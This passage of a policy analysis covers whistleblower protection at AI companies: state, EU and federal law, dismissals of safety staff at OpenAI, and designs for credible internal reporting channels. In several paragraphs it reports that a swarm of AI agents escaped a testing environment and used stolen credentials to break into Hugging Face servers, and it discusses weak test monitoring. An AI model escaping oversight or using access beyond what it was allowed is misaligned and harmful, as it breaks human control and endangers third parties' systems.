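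S. 1792 would forbid AI companies to punish engineers for reporting risks, but the government decides who keeps a security clearance. If an official revoked an engineer's clearance after the engineer complained about a classified project, the company could truthfully say it had no work left for that person.

### Three reporters

Varga's case is the easiest. If she works in California, SB 53 protects a report to her manager or the Attorney General, as long as she reasonably believes the model's help with the pathogen could lead to a catastrophe as large as the statute requires. If she does the same job in Paris under a French contract, she needs to believe that the release may breach the AI Act to be protected.

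Osei labels training data for a staffing firm whose client is an AI company. The client instructs labellers to approve answers that explain how to make a nerve agent. SB 53 does not help her, because she isn't an employee of the developer. The EU directive would help her if EU law governed her job and the instructions might breach EU law.

S. 1792 would protect Osei if she reported to a federal agency, Congress or her staffing firm. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and protects internal reports only when they go to people at that employer. So if she alerted the AI company and it told the staffing firm to drop her, she might have no claim against the AI company. The Defense Department's inspector general found a similar case at Honeywell, which directed a subcontractor to remove a worker who had spoken up.

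Brandt, an engineer, maintains the computing clusters at a Californian AI company. He learns that executives plan to let a model run its own research with almost no human checks. As far as he knows, the plan is legal. SB 53 doesn't cover him because his job does not involve safety incidents, and the general statute protects him only if he reasonably believes that the plan breaks a rule. His best move would be to read the company's published framework, which must describe how the company manages risks from internal use of its models. If the plan departs from the framework, he has a violation to report.

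| | SB 53 | EU directive | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga, safety researcher | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the release may breach EU law | Yes |
| Osei, data labeller | No | Yes, if the instructions may breach EU law | Yes, but perhaps not for a report to the client |
| Brandt, infrastructure engineer | No, though general state law covers violations | Doubtful for purely internal use | Yes, if the danger is specific enough |

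### The case against broader protection

Business groups resisted SB 53. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. Most of SB 53 concerns transparency, so these positions are weak evidence of what each group thought of its whistleblower rules.

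One objection is that reports can expose trade secrets. A safety report might describe an unreleased model in detail, and the chance of a leak grows with the number of officials who receive it. Lawmakers have done much to address this concern. SB 53 and S. 1792 protect only reports to officials and colleagues. California's Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government, and European authorities may use a trade secret only as far as they need to follow up the report. The objection is much stronger against AIWI's proposal to protect public disclosure, because nobody can withdraw a secret once it is published.

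There is a similar worry about security, since a report describing how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone who wants to cause harm. But staying silent can also harm security. S. 1792 specifically covers reports about weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model, and the person who notices an unsecured server is likely to be an insider.

Critics can also argue that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a field in which experts disagree about almost every risk. Tech Policy Press replies that federal law has used the phrase for decades. A jury in a retaliation case would decide whether Varga had reasonable grounds for concern and whether her company punished her for raising it, not whether the company should have released the model. A company can avoid such a case by not punishing the employee.

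A broad standard for protected disclosures creates a problem at an AI company that it wouldn't at a bank. Safety researchers write to their managers about possible dangers every week. If each memo can count as a protected disclosure, most of the safety team could contest an ordinary dismissal, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence to defend it. California's high threshold for a catastrophic risk limits how many employees could do this, but it also excludes many lesser dangers. A lower threshold would probably still be worth the trouble, because a company that keeps honest performance records can meet the burden, and an employee who has lost a job has few other ways to obtain the evidence.

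The last objection is that existing law already provides much of this protection. A Californian researcher may have rights under SB 53 and the general state statute, and, as AIWI points out, under federal securities law if her company materially misled its shareholders. But most of these laws overlap on violations and leave the same people unprotected when the danger is legal. The overlap also burdens reporters, because the same email could be a protected disclosure if sent to the Attorney General and a breach of contract if sent to a state senator. In June 2025, more than 20 public interest organisations urged Congress to pass S. 1792, citing retaliation and non-disclosure agreements, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. A federal law would simplify matters for someone like Brandt, provided Congress did not also use it to cancel the state protections Varga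 already has.

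## What has happened to people who raised concerns inside AI companies?

In the best-known cases, people who raised concerns inside AI companies lost their jobs or resigned. Most of them worked at OpenAI, which denies punishing anyone for speaking up and has usually accused those it dismissed of mishandling confidential information. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of these disputes, so outsiders have few documents to check either side's account against.

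### The exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. He thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He had also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have banned him from criticising the company for life. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he expected the refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth, a loss that news outlets put at $1.7–2 million in vested equity.

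People who signed also had to keep the agreement itself secret, which helps explain how OpenAI apparently used such terms from 2017 without public criticism. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed.

Kokotajlo mentioned his loss in an online comment on 11 May, and Vox published an investigation six days later. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised not to cancel any former employee's vested equity. The company then dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former staff from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved it.

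OpenAI withdrew the threat because of publicity, about a week after Kokotajlo's comment. Its anonymous hotline had opened only that April, and it could not have hidden the identity of someone who was refusing to sign a contract.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Five senators then wrote to Altman about the agreements, and a sixth, Chuck Grassley, wrote in August. The commission has taken no publicly known action, but it normally keeps investigations confidential, so its silence does not mean it rejected the complaint.

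Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter that June. Several of those who signed by name have done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Publicly criticizing one frontier company evidently doesn't always prevent someone from working at another. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, so we can't tell from their careers what would have happened if their managers had known.

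### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in the spring of 2024, reportedly over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and technical secrets better against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi summarised an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that human resources had given him an official warning for doing so. Aschenbrenner said the main official reason for his dismissal was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months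 earlier, but that the company also told him the security memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal. According to The Decoder, he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman, and this is a third possible explanation for the dismissal. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the case is especially worrying because a company's board is one of the most obvious places to take a serious security concern.

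OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers away from the sexual content. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Beiermeister said the discrimination allegation was entirely false. She seems to have voiced her objections in ordinary discussion rather than in a formal report. There is no known independent finding on either the alleged discrimination or the alleged reprisal.

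### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then gave two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the hack. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, had signed a public petition for pacing that summer.

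Much of the three researchers' work concerned monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models monitorable. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders look at them.

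The table lists what each of them says the company told them. It draws on Korbak and colleagues, NPR, and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; no details of what he said or when | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
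| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

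Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI put nothing in writing. Balesni was given a reason in an exit call and later invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns. It is unclear whether Wang received a written explanation. All three said they had heard rumours about a memo to the board that somebody had shared, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

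OpenAI has consistently said it fired the three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. On 9 October, it wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In the same statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the incidents.

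OpenAI also told NPR that the three had each broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their work with the group was part of the problem, which would fit what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. In an internal memo on 7 October, a research leader at OpenAI wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping models monitorable and giving outside auditors continuing access.

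Bloomberg reported that some of the information involved in the alleged misconduct concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). These details could be valuable to a competitor or a hacker, so OpenAI could have had a serious reason to protect them. They could also have been relevant to an investigation of how AI agents escaped.

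OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company found they had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and had set the messages to delete automatically. Many people who care about security routinely use this setting, so it isn't evidence that someone leaked a secret. But it makes it harder for an employer to check what its staff told an outsider, and harder for the staff to prove they said nothing improper.

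Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, and posted it publicly on 8 October. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear such fears but also have a stake in the question, and no available survey of OpenAI staff tests their claim. In the letter, none of them describes filing a report with Compliance or using the Integrity Line. They say staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, as OpenAI's policy encourages, so the dispute is mostly about whether ordinary discussion is safe.

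### Official inquiries

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply to a letter.

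Two official inquiries into OpenAI began around the time of the dismissals. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, neither inquiry concerns the dismissals, though investigators could come across relevant documents. None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026.

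### How would a court look at the October case?

A court in California would first ask whether the three had made a protected disclosure. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock also said this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts before judging them.

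Even if Korbak could prove that OpenAI dismissed him only for what he told METR, he might still lose. He could argue that OpenAI itself had brought METR in, but it is uncertain whether the law would then protect disclosures to METR. The three would have a stronger case if they had given a warning inside OpenAI of the kind SB 53 protects. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, but the letter does not describe a specific warning of this kind.

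*Did the people who decided to dismiss them know about their warnings?* OpenAI knew that the three worked on safety and dealt with outsiders, because it employed them to do so, but the question is whether the decision-makers knew about a particular protected report. Such knowledge is usually easy to prove on a safety team, but it is weaker evidence there than in Sergeant Marsh's helicopter unit, because managers hear concerns from almost everyone.

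*Does the timing suggest retaliation?* METR published its report on the hack in late August, about a month before the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Koch and two co-authors point out that about two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing the company to work with an outside evaluator, and that the dismissals came two days after that. If California had the 90-day presumption that Ganz and Koch recommend, it would cover any protected report that the three people dismissed had made since early July.

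But the timing also fits an ordinary search for a leaker. On 1 September, The Information published an article about security concerns over a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their work. Even if they were not the source, the search could have led OpenAI to look at their messages and find something else.

The missing details matter most in deciding whether OpenAI would have dismissed them anyway, because a general statement about a pattern of misconduct would not be clear and convincing evidence of that.

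The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were, while the researchers say the company was writing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general ban on sharing secrets without having decided what METR may see. A court would also have to consider each dismissal separately, because OpenAI might have had good grounds for dismissing one of the three but not the others.

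Comparisons with other staff could help either side. If OpenAI had only warned a product engineer who used disappearing messages with an outside contact, the researchers' case would be stronger. OpenAI could point out that 394 of its staff had publicly signed the petition for pacing. If nearly all of them kept their jobs, that would be some evidence that the company does not dismiss people just for wanting to slow down. It would be weaker evidence about how the company treats people who disagree with executives in private, because punishing hundreds of people at once is harder than punishing one.

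These are the documents that would do most to settle the matter:

| Question | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| Did they make a protected report? | Emails, messages and memos in which they warned managers or the board; any report to Compliance |
| Did the decision-makers know? | Records of who approved each dismissal and which warnings those people had received |
| Why did it happen then? | The date the investigation began, and the alert or complaint that prompted it |
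| Did they break a rule? | The policies in force on each date; written permissions for work with METR and Redwood; any surviving Signal messages; email access logs |
| Has OpenAI's reason stayed the same? | The investigation report, notes of the exit meetings and any dismissal letters |
| Would OpenAI have dismissed them anyway? | Files on staff who broke the same rules but had raised no concerns |

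OpenAI probably holds almost all of these records. Wang's account would be the easiest to check. An access log would show when she opened the executive's email, her message to the executive would show how soon she reported it, and an IT request would show whether she had already asked for her access to be removed. If all three support her, a court would want to know why an error she reported herself led to dismissal. If the log shows that she opened many of the executive's emails over several weeks, her explanation would be much less convincing.

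### People who resigned and spoke publicly

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Coxon had warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to NPR, the Hugging Face hack contributed to the resignation, even though it involved a rival's agents. Coxon's concern was therefore partly about the whole industry, so Anthropic's internal channel could not have fully resolved it.

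David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), by Digital Market Reports, quotes Robinson calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

It is unclear whether Coxon or Robinson first used a formal channel, or what answer they got if they did. Robinson's job would have offered many chances to raise concerns informally, because writing a company's safety reports requires asking other teams about their risks.

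Both could at least criticise their former employers openly, which OpenAI's exit agreements would have made very expensive before May 2024. An Anthropic co-founder wrote in July 2024 that the company had also been removing similar clauses since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI notes that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for stating that no such agreement can prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and gave OpenAI and Google 7 out of 10.

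### Why successful reports rarely become public

There is no well-documented public case in which an employee used an AI company's formal channel to report a serious danger, the company fixed it, and the employee's career continued as before. Such cases may well exist. Anthropic, for example, began removing its restrictive clauses before they were publicly discussed in July 2024. An employee might have asked for the change, or managers might have been reacting to what was happening to OpenAI.

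The closest thing to a well-documented internal warning comes from OpenAI, which apparently failed to heed it in time. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on schedule. Constantin attributes this account to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

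OpenAI later built new monitors and tested them on a replay of the incident, where they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This supports the two employees' view that better monitoring was possible and worth having, though it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack after seeing how it happened. If executives had acted on the warning immediately, the breach might never have happened, and the public would probably never have heard about the warning.

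When a company fixes a problem that an employee reported, almost nobody has a reason to publicize it. The employee got what she wanted, still works there and is bound by a confidentiality agreement. The company may be proud of the result, but announcing it would mean admitting that one of its models had been dangerous. Journalists would also struggle to write a story about an accident that did not happen.

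Many failures also stay hidden. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described people as "sort of individually giving up". Very few of the roughly 14 who left became public cases. Some may have left for ordinary reasons, while others may have raised a concern without effect. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also gave departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

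Press reports alone can't show how AI companies usually respond to employees who raise concerns. Suppose that 100 employees raise serious concerns in a year. The companies fix 70 of the problems, ignore 25, and dismiss the other five employees. Three of those five go to the press, and nobody else involved speaks publicly. Every case the public hears about would then be a dismissal, although only 5% of the people who raised concerns lost their jobs. The public would hear about the same three cases if the companies had fixed 10 problems and ignored 85.

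## Which design features would make an internal AI channel credible?

Nobody has published a trial in which some AI companies adopted a protective feature and others did not, so the case for each feature has to start from a recorded failure. Academic research offers limited help. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) found only 34 empirical studies in ranked journals that examined what happens after a report. Of these, 31 looked only at the whistleblower's side, and the field relies heavily on studies that question people only once. Such studies can show that whistleblowers suffered, but not whether a different procedure would have protected them.

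### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. Beri usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the report and the motives, mostly from interviews and established news outlets. Beri left a field blank when the sources did not settle it, so many results are ranges. For example, 17 people clearly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the rate is 57–67%.

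Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37% of cases), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Reporting damaged the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

At least 26 of the 30 acted partly for moral reasons and at least ten partly from a grudge, so at least six had both motives. A company that turned away everyone with a grudge would therefore turn away some people with a serious and accurate concern.

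The sample has major limitations, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. Retaliation makes a better news story, so cases involving it may be overrepresented, and anonymous reporters are almost certainly underrepresented. The judgements about motive also depend heavily on one reader, Beri, who built the dataset under Baker's supervision.

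Beri and Baker wrote their ten recommendations for a government office covering the whole AI industry. Some, such as paying whistleblowers a share of the fine, would not work inside a company. Others would, including anonymous reporting, good cybersecurity, enough staff, and advice for people unsure whether they have grounds to report.

### What company hotlines achieve

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by sending each four inquiries about alleged misconduct, two about finances and two about harassment or discrimination. At 20% of the companies, Soltes met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. But more than 90% of companies replied in good time.

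A prompt reply does not mean that anyone investigates. Soltes notes that officers at the bank Wells Fargo received numerous hotline reports about fraudulent customer accounts and did not follow them up. At the security company ADT, more than seven calls over two years could have exposed a theft scheme that cost the company more than $100,000. ADT's forensic audit manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

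The largest set of figures comes from a vendor, NAVEX, whose *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations that received 2.37 million reports in 2025. Across all of them, investigators substantiated 45% of harassment allegations and 32% of discrimination allegations, but only 16% of retaliation allegations. NAVEX counts partly correct reports as substantiated and leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, so its rates are not comparable with the military's 2% of all closed complaints. The low rate for retaliation suggests that it is hard to prove in ordinary companies too, although retaliation complaints may also be weaker on average.

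Companies whose staff report more concerns internally seem to have fewer legal problems. AIWI has cited Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which studied nearly two million internal reports. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier version, reports that when a company's use of its system was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This may be because well-run companies have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Even so, the result should reassure executives who fear that a busy channel means trouble.

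### A recipient whom managers do not control

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring took their concern to executives, who replied that the models had to ship on schedule. An executive with a launch date to meet has a reason to play down a warning that would delay it. Concerns should therefore go to someone whom the company's independent directors appoint and pay, and whom only they can dismiss. That person also needs direct access to test results. Without it, they would depend on the teams under investigation for evidence, as the Intelligence Community Inspector General often does.

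Outsourcing the hotline is not enough to make an internal channel credible, because managers still decide what happens next if the outside firm only forwards reports. More than 90% of the companies that Soltes tested had outsourced their hotlines.

American aviation has had a reporting system with an independent recipient for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots.

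By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA said in a federal filing that reports keep coming in because people can bypass both their employer and the regulator.

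The number of reports is good evidence that people will use such a channel, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents its channel has prevented. In its alerts, NASA only asks the responsible organisation to consider a fix. An airline also has less reason to resent a report about a confusing clearance than an AI executive has to resent a challenge to a launch.

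The military record is less encouraging about independence. The Defense Department's inspector general is legally more independent than the inspectors general inside the services, but according to POGO, it dismissed military cases without a full investigation at more than twice the rate they did. Independence doesn't prevent an office from being overworked or badly run.

Directors also depend on executives for most of what they know. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published safety rules and found that only three provided for a board-level committee to oversee risk. OpenAI shared the top score on this criterion, partly because its board can reverse a safety decision. That power is of little use if directors hear about a dispute only from the executives they would have to overrule.

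The recipient should therefore send serious reports unedited to the independent directors, and not to executives who sit on the board. A company with an oversight body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could send copies there too. These measures would cost a senior salary and slow the process somewhat, because an outsider needs longer than a research manager to understand a technical concern. They would not help if the directors did not want to know about the problem, so employees also need another place to raise concerns.

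### Anonymous contact and a log of who opens the file

At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports came from people who did not give their names. A channel that required names would probably lose many of these reports. But anonymous reports are harder to investigate. The median organisation substantiated 34% of them, compared with 50% of named reports, and the reporter returned to the system in only 31% of anonymous cases.

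Some people who handle reports also distrust anonymous ones. The Journal of Accountancy describes a study in which audit committee members found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. A company can reduce both problems by letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter and requiring the same first steps for every report.

Staff with access to case files are a separate risk to confidentiality. GAO found in 2019 that some Pentagon staff could read whistleblower records they did not need. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdogs Allowed Some Improper Access to Whistleblower Files* adds that Marine Corps staff could see other offices' cases. When people reported misconduct inside the Defense Department inspector general's own office, its guidance did not tell investigators to avoid identifying them when interviewing the accused.

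A company could log every person who opens a file and let the reporter see the log. That would cost little, because most case management software can already do it. Logs would make it easier to find out who leaked, though no available record shows that they prevent leaks.

Anonymity often fails on small teams, because a manager can guess which of four people wrote a report. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a surrogate can represent a dissenter at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This keeps the dissenter's name out of the proceedings, but does not hide the source of a fact that only four people know. Whoever receives the reports might help more by regularly asking everyone on such a team the same questions about safety, so that nobody has to start an inquiry alone. Companies could also pool their reports through a body like NASA's, although rivals might still recognise which AI model a report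 describes.

None of this makes anonymous reporting safe on a small team. A fair rule would presume that the team's managers know who reported, so that the reporter does not have to prove that they knew in a reprisal case.

### Which reports count, and who may hear them

Poor monitoring of a training run may not be illegal. If a company protects only reports of illegality, an employee has to identify a law it breaks before she can safely report it. The company should protect anyone who reports a practice they reasonably believe creates a serious risk, even if the practice is legal and the belief turns out to be wrong.

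Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That test suits AI better than a "substantial and specific danger" standard because a researcher can explain why better monitoring would lower a risk without knowing who would otherwise be harmed or when. This argument is theoretical, since no data are available on whether reporters fare better under such a test.

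Broad protection burdens a company where safety researchers write warnings every week. IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* also points out that employees may misjudge a situation and report wrongly. A company could limit the burden by starting its formal deadlines only when someone sends a report to the named recipient. It should still protect people who raise a concern in an ordinary memo or meeting, because several people in the known disputes at OpenAI seem to have raised theirs that way.

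The clearest example of a rule change that altered results comes from the FBI. After Congress added ordinary supervisors to the list of people approved to receive reports, far fewer retaliation complaints failed because the employee had reported to the wrong person. These supervisors worked inside the bureau, so the example is better evidence for having many recipients than for having outside ones.

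The main reason to let staff report concerns outside the organization is that internal channels can be slow. One CIA officer was still waiting for a ruling after about 630 days. An AI company should therefore say in writing that staff may go to the authorities at any time, without reporting internally first.

American law gives employees another reason to report outside the company. AIWI notes that, under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, don't protect people who report only internally. They must also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company that urges staff to keep a securities concern internal may be urging them to give up this protection.

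Companies will worry about leaks, and some of the information is very valuable. The best protection is a precise list of the regulators, lawmakers, lawyers and evaluators whom staff may contact, with a secure way to reach each one and a description of what each may see. The list need not include journalists. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about whether its rules on outside contact were clear. A written list would have protected the researchers if they had followed it, and would have made any violation much easier for OpenAI to prove. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that companies with busier internal channels had more reports to regulators.

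### An outside judge, and a burden on the employer

At OpenAI, investigators and a manager agree on the outcome of a misconduct case, and no frontier company is known to let an outsider decide whether it retaliated. A company could give that decision to a retired judge or an experienced arbitrator and allow appeals to a second outsider.

There is some direct evidence that outside review changes results. The first intelligence case to reach an external panel ended in a reversal, though this is only one case. When three investigators re-examined 156 Pentagon files, they disputed 53% of the decisions, but they worked for the same inspector general and so were not really outsiders. Both reviews still show that a second reader can find serious mistakes.

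An arbitrator paid by the company may favor it to keep getting work. Staff representatives should therefore have an equal say in choosing arbitrators, who should serve fixed terms. Employees should also keep their right to sue. The arbitrator needs access to all the relevant records, but AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to withhold discussions about reports and investigations. The company should give up that option in advance for reprisal cases. In return, the arbitrator could read secret material on company premises under a confidentiality agreement. Arbitrators mostly need to know why a manager acted and rarely need the technical details of a model.

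If the company acts against a reporter within a year of the report, it should also have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. SB 53 already sets this standard of proof for the employees it covers. A year is long enough to include one annual review and one round of share awards, which Ganz and Koch's 90-day presumption could miss.

The evidence for this burden is mixed. Many military complaints failed because investigators decided that the commander would have done the same thing anyway, so requiring stronger proof of that could matter a great deal. The Navy officer who challenged his superior's recommendation to revoke his clearance won because the contrary evidence was not clear and convincing. Yet inspectors general upheld about the same share of fully investigated complaints from soldiers as from civil servants, even though civil servants' employers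 had to meet the harder test.

Some employees will file a report because they expect to lose their jobs. The company can answer them with dated records of the warnings it gave them earlier, and it should be free to finish a disciplinary process that began before the report. Beri and Baker's findings are a reason not to reject these reports outright, because people with a grievance can be right about a danger.

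Written reasons would make the judge's work easier. Korbak said OpenAI gave him nothing in writing when it dismissed him. A year after a dismissal, neither side may remember exactly what the other said. A company should have to give its reasons within two working days, and should not be able to later add reasons it already knew about. This idea rests on a single disputed set of dismissals, but it would take very little effort to follow. Lawyers may respond with vague letters, and a full explanation might expose a colleague who complained. The company could give sensitive details to the judge alone, and the judge could count an unnecessarily vague letter against the company.

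### Keeping the job and the shares while the case is open

A remedy cannot return someone to a project that has already ended. Military reprisal investigations have taken well over a year on average, and the Navy officer had retired by the time he won. AI employees can also lose shares worth more than their salaries, as Kokotajlo expected to.

The outside judge should be able to order interim protection within a week if the employee shows reasonable cause to suspect reprisal. Her pay and share vesting would continue, and she would keep her role unless the company had a documented security reason to remove her access.

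For an engineer on $557,000 a year, the median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, 66 days of pay and shares would cost the company about $101,000. It would sometimes pay this to someone who deserved dismissal. Plenty of evidence shows that delay hurts people who raise concerns, but no available record shows whether interim orders save their careers.

Deadlines are the other remedy for delay, but the Pentagon's experience shows that they do little on their own. Its inspector general missed them in most investigations in 2018, and missing them had no effect on the cases. An AI company that misses the deadline for answering a safety concern should need written approval from a named independent director before releasing the model. If the judge misses the deadline in a reprisal case, the employee's interim protection should continue.

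Investigators can also meet a deadline by investigating less. NAVEX found that organisations closed 15–25% of reports within a day, depending on the category, and warned that many of these cases were still under investigation in another department. A company should therefore treat the deadline as met only when the employee has received a reasoned answer.

Some dangers need action in less than a week. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical employee on a government AI project could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Somebody might use that power for sabotage, so she suggests requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour.

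### Published counts

The US military upholds about 2% of reprisal complaints, a rate that can be calculated because its inspector general publishes the totals. The same calculation isn't possible for the intelligence agencies or any AI company. A company should publish how many reports it received, closed without investigation, investigated, upheld, settled and still had open, with separate figures for safety concerns and reprisal complaints, and the median time to an answer.

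The totals matter as much as the rates, because a company could raise its rate by excluding complaints it closed for lack of information, as NAVEX's method does.

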